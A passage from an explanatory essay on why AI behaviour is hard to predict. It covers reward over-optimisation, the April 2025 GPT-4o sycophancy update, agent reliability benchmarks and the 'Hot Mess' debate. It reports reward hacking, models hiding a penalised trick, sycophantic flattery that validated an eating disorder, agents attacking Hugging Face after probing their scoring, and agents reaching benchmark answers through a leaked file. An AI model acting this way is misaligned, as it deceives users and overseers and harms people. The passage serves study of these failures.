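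Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results. But the artificial judge was right by definition, so the experiment left out cases where real judges prefer an answer that only looks good.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar rise and fall with training methods that don't use a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the pattern and may have made it worse.

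If over-optimisation is hard to remove, developers can limit how hard they optimise, one of the remedies that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews. They then need to know where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer that the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted divergence from the original chatbot. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and risks doing harm. Doubling the safe amount of optimisation therefore means roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted the best results well, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about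 equally well. These experiments also used a reward model as the judge, so nobody yet knows whether the formula holds for human preferences.

Developers can also pause training at intervals to retrain the reward model on fresh judgements of the chatbot's current answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final true score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains.

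Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own models were too weak to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the AI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their test was scored.

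### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. On 28 April it began to withdraw the update because ChatGPT had become *sycophantic*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern of single-mindedly pursuing human approval, typically through flattery and agreement. OpenAI gave its account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

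OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The post-mortem reports no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so its role is likely but unproven.

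Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on collections of prompts, and the results were generally good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers who talked to the model. Some said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the test results and the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

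The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured immediate approval, and training had just pushed the model towards answers that win it. The trial counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the chatbot. When an evaluation shares a weakness with the reward, over-optimisation makes the results look better. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

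Besides flattering users, the released version of the chatbot validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg example in which somebody pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and the chatbot supplied them.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and spent about a day restoring the previous version. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when its metrics are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.

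### Predicting the failure from the proxy

A fair objection to this view is that such failures have little to do with chance. If a reward model overrates agreeable answers, any chatbot trained hard enough on it should become more agreeable, whereas behaviour that the training objective leaves unspecified can differ from one training run to the next. Someone who examined the proxy carefully could therefore predict the failure.

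In some cases the behaviour is clearly foreseeable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Anyone who knew that could guess that a chatbot trained on it would apologise often. People at OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it.

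Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, put the reply to a proper test. Developers often edit a reward model to cure a fault, for instance by lowering the scores it gives to headings and bullet points, and usually have to train the chatbot again to find out what the edit does. The researchers tried to work it out beforehand, using the formula

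change in a feature ≈ κ × Cov(feature, change in reward)

The feature might be the number of headings in an answer. Cov is the covariance, calculated across answers to the same question, and κ depends on the length and speed of training. The calculation needs only a sample of the current chatbot's answers and the scores that the old and new reward models give them. If the edit mainly raises the scores of answers with many headings, the chatbot should start to produce more headings.

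The team made eight edits to a reward model and fixed their forecasts before running 54 training runs from six versions of a small language model. For the edits they analysed, the formula gave a consistent forecast for 20 changes in behaviour and got the direction of all 20 right. It also accounted for 82% of the measured change in the main features. These results are impressive for a method that requires no training, and they support the claim that proxy failures are systematic.

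Under two of the eight edits, the answers grew uncontrollably longer, until 48% of them under one edit and 30% under the other hit the maximum length. The team left these two edits out of the analysis under a rule it had set in advance, although they are the ones a developer would most want a warning about. The forecasts of overall harm also became less accurate as training went on. Over the first 30 steps, the method ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap between the proxy score and the score from stronger judges (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). By step 200 the ranking of the deliberate edits had reversed, although the ranking of three ordinary upgrades to the reward model held up. The covariance describes the chatbot's answers at the time of the forecast, and further training changes those answers.

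Fixing a known fault can also lead to a different one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias in a reward model redirects the optimisation pressure. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers detected a model using a trick and penalised it, and the model learned to hide the trick rather than stop using it.

The reply therefore holds best over short stretches of training, for features that somebody has thought to measure. The theory of omitted attributes supports this conclusion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine can keep improving outcomes if people repeatedly revise its proxy to cover what matters most at the time, and if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between revisions. Holding every omitted attribute constant would also work, but that is difficult without a complete list of them.

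Wang and colleagues forecast the gap between proxy and quality without having to name the feature that will go wrong, but their forecast requires a second judge that is more trustworthy than the proxy. In April 2025, the closest OpenAI had to such a judge was a few testers who felt that something was off.

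## The view that better models become more predictable

An engineer might answer both arguments by proposing a better model, since a system that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to surprise its users. If progress on the ordinary test carries over to new cameras, cities and users, developers will remove most of the unpredictability by continuing to raise the average score.

### A straight line through a thousand models

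The best evidence that progress carries over to new data comes from image classifiers. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests to the neural networks of the time. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from the same source as its training data and on images from a different source, then plotted the two against each other.

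Classical theory gave little reason to expect a pattern. Its guarantees have the form

|ordinary accuracy − shifted accuracy| ≤ distance between the two distributions

which allows the points to scatter anywhere within a band, and the band is wide unless the two sources are nearly the same. In most of the comparisons, the points instead fell very close to a straight line.

| Ordinary test | Shifted test | Models | R² |
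|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
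| Wildlife cameras | Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The usual ways of improving a model moved it along the line. Larger networks, longer training and more data from the same source raised accuracy on both the ordinary test and the new data, and training on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 lowered both. A developer who sees the ordinary score rise can therefore expect the score on this kind of new data to rise by the amount the line predicts.

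The lines are straight only when accuracy is rescaled. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so Miller and colleagues plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. On this *probit* scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

They also offer a simple theory of where such a line could come from. Suppose there are two classes, and the examples of each form a bell-shaped cloud in a space with very many dimensions. A linear classifier puts a flat boundary between the clouds, and its accuracy is Φ(distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary ÷ width of the cloud). Now let a distribution shift multiply the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, and push the centres some way in a random direction. In a space with so many dimensions, a random push is almost certain to run nearly parallel to the boundary, so it hardly matters. What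 remains is

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

and the factor α/γ is the same for every classifier, good or bad. Miller and colleagues simulated a shift with α/γ = 0.7. Putting three ordinary accuracies into the formula with that value gives the following.

| Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap | Shifted errors ÷ ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 points | 1.8 |
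| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 points | 5.2 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 points | 15 |

Better models on such a line fail less often, but their test scores become a poorer guide to how often they fail. The second and third columns support the optimistic view, since errors on the new data fall from 18.5% to 1.5% and the gap almost closes. But the last column shows that someone relying on test scores would have underestimated the weakest model's errors in use by a factor of less than two, and the best model's by a factor of 15.

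Broader training data can lift a model above the usual line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on new data. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife. Miller and colleagues guess that ImageNet's more varied camera angles made the models better at handling unfamiliar viewpoints. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, pretraining raised both scores, but after fine-tuning the models stayed on the old line. When ImageNet models were applied to CIFAR-10 and its newer copy without fine-tuning, the gap between the two scores narrowed but did not close. Part of the usual gap therefore seems to come from training on one particular dataset, and more varied data help with that part.

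### Scatter around the line

These results are mostly compatible with the retraining experiments, in which models with equal test scores behaved differently on new data. An R² of 0.996 leaves 0.4% of the variance between models unexplained, so a typical model is about 6% of a standard deviation (the square root of 0.004) from the line. If two thirds of the models score between 50% and 84% on the new images, the standard deviation is about 17 percentage points, and the typical distance from the line is about one point. That difference is too small to notice on a plot that also includes random forests, but a buyer choosing between two good models might notice it.

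Each dot on the plot is also an average, so the line predicts how many errors to expect on new data, but not which ones.

To use a line, developers also need to know its slope, and measuring accuracy on the new data requires labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes counting how often two models agree on new images, which requires no labels. The rate of agreement can follow its own line, which helps developers estimate accuracy.

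Under some shifts in data, there is no linear relationship between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in images of breast tissue on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and strong *data augmentation*, which means training on artificially altered copies of the images, only reduced it. The new hospital differed mainly in how it stained and photographed its slides, which is an ordinary change for a medical system to encounter.

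Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the pattern (R² = 0.44). The theory suggests why. It assumes that a shift stretches the clouds equally in all directions, but plain noise does not, because natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. When the researchers shaped the noise to match the images' own variation, R² rose to 0.93. That is a good result for such a simple theory, but developers cannot yet use it to predict whether a given shift will behave like fog or like noise.

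The line can even slope downwards, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. They add that shortcut features can have the same effect by crowding out the more complex features that matter. In such cases, the model with the best ordinary test score would be one of the worst to use.

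### Language models up to GPT-4

Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot can decline to answer, which gives it another way to fail. Its users choose what to ask, so it matters a great deal whether they can guess which questions it will answer correctly.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest of which were 2023 versions of GPT-4. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science, and practical tasks such as reformatting a list of drugs. The researchers asked people how hard such questions were and used the answers to rate each question from 0 to 100, where 100 means the average person would be expected to fail. They gave the models every question in 15 wordings and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*, which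 covers refusals and text that didn't answer the question.

The models made more errors on harder questions, so human intuition about difficulty was of some use in predicting errors. But the larger models and those trained on human feedback had improved mostly on hard questions, and they still failed on some very easy ones. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor on questions of medium and high difficulty, but not clearly better on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions in any subject, after allowing for lucky guesses in the science test. The one real exception to these failures on easy questions was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

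The newer models had also nearly stopped declining to answer. Suppose, for illustration, that an old model gets 30 questions in 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Accuracy has doubled, but the reader has 15 more wrong answers to catch. Zhou and colleagues track this with the ratio incorrect ÷ (incorrect + avoidant), which rises from 29% to 88% in the example and rose sharply with scale in their data. People asked to check the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. The models' errors and the checkers' errors were both rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

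Changing the wording of a question affected the newer models less, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues do not think this was inevitable. They suggest that developers rewarded high benchmark scores, which a model can raise without getting every easy question right, and penalised answers that looked hesitant. Training with different goals might produce different behaviour. The tests left out models that use external tools or reason at length before answering, so the results reflect the field around 2023 and are a poor basis for judging current systems.

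### Fifteen agents, five attempts each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 newer models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data that the agents' tools returned, and made the tools fail at random 20% of the time. They then scored each agent on four dimensions:

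- *consistency*, whether it gets the same result, takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time
- *robustness*, how much of its accuracy survives the rewording, the format changes and the faults
- *predictability*, which they use in a narrow sense for whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success
- *safety*, how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

Overall reliability is the average of the first three. Outcome consistency is the (2p − 1)² score described earlier, averaged over the tasks. An agent that solves a task four times in five scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 on it, and one that solves it three times in five scores 0.04. With only five attempts per task, the score slightly overstates how consistent erratic agents are. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because on some tasks it would get the same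 result at least four times by luck.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The same team's web page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. These are five of the 15 agents on the page, sorted by accuracy.

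| Accuracy | Consistency of outcome | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The least accurate agent is among the more consistent ones because it fails nearly everything every time. Consistency is lowest among agents of middling accuracy and recovers among the most accurate, which supports the optimistic view more than the team's summary suggests. Whether the improvement in reliability is "small" also depends on how it is measured. Between the last row and the second, the gap to a perfect reliability score shrinks by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the failure rate shrinks by 70%. Reliability lags behind accuracy across these agents, but not by much.

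A score of 0.85 still leaves plenty of inconsistency. An agent would get that score if, on about a quarter of its tasks, one run in five had a different outcome from the other four, and all five runs agreed on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. They set the *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero wherever the models allowed it. The remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the server. Agents may be less consistent in normal use, where the temperature is higher.

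The clearest argument for the optimistic view, which Rabanser and colleagues accept, is that a perfectly accurate agent must be perfectly consistent. More generally, an agent with average accuracy a must have a consistency score of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The researchers reply that agents are far from accurate enough on realistic tasks for this to guarantee consistency, and that people will keep devising harder tasks. Their reply is convincing for an agent at 80%. For a fixed, narrow job at which an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time, the optimistic view is right about consistency, although the argument doesn't cover how serious the remaining failures might be.

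An excellent accuracy figure can also mask low consistency. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 language models on a medical assessment task, running each three times. Several models were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed outright on at least one run. Anyone who had tried them only once would probably have ranked them among the best.

### Confidence that tracks success

An agent that fails unpredictably would be much less trouble if it flagged its doubtful answers. Doing this well involves two separate abilities. *Calibration* is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how reliably the agent gives higher confidence scores to its successes than to its failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every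 failure and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random scores would give about 0.5.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing its successes from its failures. If the agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check.

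Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has barely changed, and in some of the newest models it got worse. An agent can score well on calibration but poorly on discrimination. If it reported 100% confidence in everything and succeeded 80% of the time, it would score 0.80 for calibration and 0.50 for discrimination. The most accurate agent, in the top row of the table, scored 0.80 and 0.54. Its calibration is much better than that of the weakest agents, but its greater accuracy alone could explain this, without any better judgement of its own work. The agent in the second row is slightly less accurate, but its confidence scores are far more informative, so it is probably the better choice for a firm that plans to have staff check the doubtful cases.

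The most recent models also committed far fewer rule violations in the τ-bench conversations, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind. Robustness was mixed. Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered data formats, but many still did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions.

Outsiders have found faults in this work, and the team has corrected some of them. Four readers reported an error in the preprint's consistency formula, which gave a score of zero to any task whose five outcomes were not all the same, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. The team also found that its agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file on the test computer and through online copies of the benchmark, and it blocked the routes it had found. Neither correction changed the overall conclusion.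 A reviewer on the site PREreview raises objections that are harder to fix, questioning the equal weighting of the scores, the reliance on agents' own reports of their confidence, and the use of another language model to judge how harmful a violation was. The reviewer also asks whether the 12 metrics overlap, in which case the average would count the same property twice.

Two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The team also has not tested the newest models. According to its page, it had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, and more capable systems have followed.

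### Random and consistent errors

Even if total error falls, the character of what remains might change. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether the failures of more capable models will be consistent mistakes or erratic ones. They start from a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the right answer, and variance measures how much individual outputs scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

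error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. Statisticians usually compute variance across retrained models, but Hägele and colleagues keep one model fixed and ask it the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times.

Coding tasks make the arithmetic easy, because each test of the program counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For a test that passes with probability p, the average output is p and the right answer is 1. The squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and they add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues also depends on the variance, since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p). Their score depends on the amount of variance, while error-incoherence depends on the variance's share of the error. A model can therefore become more predictable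 by one measure and less predictable by the other, as in this invented case with 100 tasks.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves | 40 | 85 |
| Always fails | 40 | 5 |
| Solves half the time | 20 | 10 |
| Total error | 50% | 10% |
| Consistency score | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Error-incoherence | 10% | 25% |

The newer model is better, since it fails a fifth as often and has half as many tasks on which nobody can predict what it will do. Its error-incoherence is higher only because consistent failures have declined faster than erratic ones. A rise in error-incoherence therefore means that a larger share of a model's remaining failures will look random, not that the model has become less predictable overall.

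Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a logarithmic version of the same decomposition, and two other versions gave similar results. Their firmest finding was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

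Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the repeated answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* replies that this may be due to the questions. Whichever model was reasoning, a short plausible argument might support only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. The experiment cannot rule that out. An unusually long chain of reasoning would give a user reason to ask again either way, but the explanation matters for claims about what longer reasoning does to a model. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

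### Does scale make errors more random?

The optimistic view depends on how large models compare with small ones. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. Errors fell in every group as the models grew, and fell fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest ones it tended to rise, because bias shrank faster than variance, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

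They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, and variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

They conclude from these results that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence, and that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a writer who posts as RobertM accuses them of selective emphasis. He argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. For the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell on four of five groups of questions and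 rose slightly on the hardest. He also objects that the small networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, and that this has no bearing on whether a capable system would pursue a bad goal.

His main complaint is that the paper's measure, error-incoherence, would be nearly 100% for a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, even though that model would hardly ever be wrong. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, agreed with the arithmetic and answered that this "does seem like a much better position to be in". He also defended simple measurements as better predictors of future systems than thought experiments.

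Hägele and colleagues conceded, in a reply made on their behalf, that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing, especially their blog post summarising the work, overstated its implications for AI safety. The later version of *The Hot Mess of AI* replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the website of the conference that accepted the paper still uses the original term. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

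Larger models make fewer errors of both kinds. Erratic errors decline faster than the other kind on easy questions, but may decline more slowly on the hardest ones. The evidence on the effect of size comes from fairly small models and mostly from multiple-choice tests, so the trend on the hardest questions may not hold for the strongest current systems.

Asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers reduces erratic errors but not consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a set of graduate-level science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and did not change the bias. For example, if a model's squared bias is 0.06 and its variance is 0.04, its error is 0.10, and 40% of that comes from variance. Averaging four answers reduces the error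 to 0.07, with 14% from variance. Averaging 32 reduces it to 0.061, almost all of which comes from bias and would remain however many more answers were averaged.

The method takes 32 times as much computing, and it requires that the model can answer the same question again from the same starting point. An agent often can't return to its starting point, because actions such as sending a refund or deleting a file change the conditions for its next attempt.

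## The view that some unpredictability is an acceptable price

A firm that lets an agent issue refunds knows that some refunds will be wrong. It may use the agent anyway, because the alternatives are worse or because the mistakes cost little. People who reason this way can accept that training leaves much of a system's behaviour undetermined, and that better models won't soon fix this, and still think the systems are worth having.

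### Expecting surprises and accepting them

Most AI researchers expect surprising behaviour, though that does not mean they approve of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of the respondents who answered questions about the most advanced AI systems in 2043, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69.1% that at least some would frequently surprise humans.

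Each question drew about 650 answers, so the sampling error is only three or four percentage points. The 15% response rate is a bigger concern, although Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the version published in 2025 that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The wording also limits what the figures mean. Someone could answer "very likely" while expecting only a few experimental systems to surprise their makers and all the others to behave as expected. An unexpected way to reach a goal may also be what the user wanted.

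Neither question was about whether the respondents would accept such behaviour, and their other answers don't show whether they would. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose a faster one, 35% a slower one and 27% the current one. About 70% wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* attributes the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 to hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents. The attack was an early case of the first trait. Many researchers had expected something like it. OpenAI treated it as a security incident.

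Acceptance is easier to observe among people who build products. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six practitioners at five companies. All six worried that their systems might act unpredictably, and the researchers concluded that practitioners see some unpredictability as an inevitable result of machine learning. Six interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, and they took place before chatbots and agents became widespread. They are more useful as evidence of what the practitioners did about the problem.

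| Field | Precautions | Plan for a mistake in use |
|---|---|---|
| General software, first interviewee | Decide which errors are acceptable, prepare for incidents | React and apologise |
| General software, second interviewee | Representative training data, training for the designer | React and apologise, write a fuller plan later |
| Healthcare | Remove functions, use machine learning for less | Collect feedback, add the mistake to the training data |
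| Process industry | Trace errors to their causes | Pilot before full release, fix reported problems |
| Consulting | Run the system only in confined spaces | Oversee pilots, cut functions, fix bugs |
| Vehicles | Validate the model | Backup systems |

The healthcare developer reported that removing functions had reduced the number of unexplained results, and that the team had so far explained every faulty one. This is a fairly demanding standard for accepting unpredictability. Intending to apologise and deal with each case as it comes is a much weaker one, and Vakkuri and colleagues count it as a sign of low commitment.

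### Tasks that nobody can write rules for

Some tasks, such as transcribing speech, have no exact method. The word "fifteen" sounds different depending on the speaker, accent and room, and it can sound like "fifty". Nobody has written rules that turn every recording into the right words, so developers fit a model to recordings that people have transcribed. It seems unfair to criticise the model for only approximating correct rules that nobody has.

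The statistician Leo Breiman made a similar case to his own profession in 2001, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. One culture assumes a particular model of how nature produced the data, while the other treats the mechanism as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought that statisticians had relied far too heavily on the first approach, and that this had kept them from working on interesting problems while researchers in other fields made progress on speech and image recognition. He wanted people to judge a model by how accurately it predicts.

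The same essay that argues for judging models by their predictions also described early on why a good score is not enough to choose between them. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. He was mainly concerned with what it meant for explanations, since different variables appear important in different models. Underspecification is the same problem in practice, because models with similar test scores can behave differently in use.

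The argument's weak point is its assumption that there is no alternative to the learned system. A hospital that wants to turn doctors' dictation into prescriptions could pay typists, or use the software only for letters. It could also check the software's output against a fixed rule. No rule can reliably tell "fifteen" from "fifty" by sound, but a simple one can stop any dose above the safe maximum. The healthcare developer who cut functions made this kind of choice. Developers decide how much of a product to leave to learning, and the lack of rules for one part of a task doesn't excuse unpredictability in the rest.

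Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that a system of fixed rules can also handle new cases badly if its designers specified it poorly. A hospital that replaced its speech model with hand-written rules would probably get a system that performed worse overall and still made errors in unexpected places.

### Unforeseen moves and foreseeable results

A system that is better than its makers at some task has to do things they would not have thought of. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky use the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers had stored a move they had chosen for every position, Deep Blue would have played no better than they did. The programmers gave up predicting its moves in return for a machine they had good reason to trust to play towards a win.

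Even that trust fell short of certainty, since Deep Blue lost the first game of the match. But the trade was clearly good for the programmers, and people who accept unpredictability would like to make it elsewhere, because a user who can count on an agent's result doesn't need to know how the agent will do the job.

Chess is unusually well suited to accepting some unpredictability in exchange for better performance. The rules define a win exactly, and the players want nothing else from the final position. The program can't make an illegal move, and no legal move harms anybody. Some other work comes close, such as writing mathematical proofs in a formal language. A program can check every step, so a strange proof is as good as a familiar one.

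Most errands are harder to specify. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to get her to Lisbon by Friday for under £200. The agent could do it by cancelling her trip home for Christmas and spending the credit, or by claiming a student discount she isn't entitled to. Either would meet her request, but she would be furious because she also cares how the agent does it. She couldn't have listed in advance every method she would object to. This is the problem of omitted attributes again, and here one careless instruction is enough to cause it.

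The remedy would be to specify the desired result more completely, which works if someone can do it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves used Deep Blue to warn that engineers cannot check that a more general system will behave safely in every situation, and would therefore have to verify what the system is trying to do. Verifying this is much harder than checking who won a game of chess.

### People and medicines

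People already rely on many things they don't fully understand. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades while researchers still argue about how it works. Employers choose accountants by their qualifications and references, without knowing how their brains work. Anyone who insists on a complete account of how an AI system works asks more of it than of a colleague. The vehicle developer whom Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed used people as the benchmark, and aimed for a system that does less harm than humans in the same situation.

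This argument is serious, because demanding full understanding would rule out a great deal of good medicine. But patients accept a medicine with an unknown mechanism only if somebody has measured its effects. Regulators require trials on patients before a medicine is sold, and doctors prescribe it within dose limits and report side effects. A medicine also stays the same from year to year, so what doctors learn about it remains useful, whereas a radiographer's knowledge of a model goes out of date when the supplier retrains it.

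The comparison with people is also flawed, because copies of a model share the same blind spots. Accountants have different ones, so one often catches another's mistake, whereas a weakness that would be a nuisance in one employee can affect every client of a widely copied model on the same day. An accountant can also lose a licence, and can explain a decision when questioned. AI researchers doubt that software will soon be able to explain its decisions as well. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 61% of the respondents to one question thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice.

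Courts have long distinguished people from machines. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recount a 1957 American case in which a driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing the road improperly. The court reasoned that a driver, however efficient, is not a mechanical robot that could have avoided the accident. This implies that a self-driving car would have to meet a standard for safe products, which may be stricter than the standard for careful people.

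### Cheap mistakes

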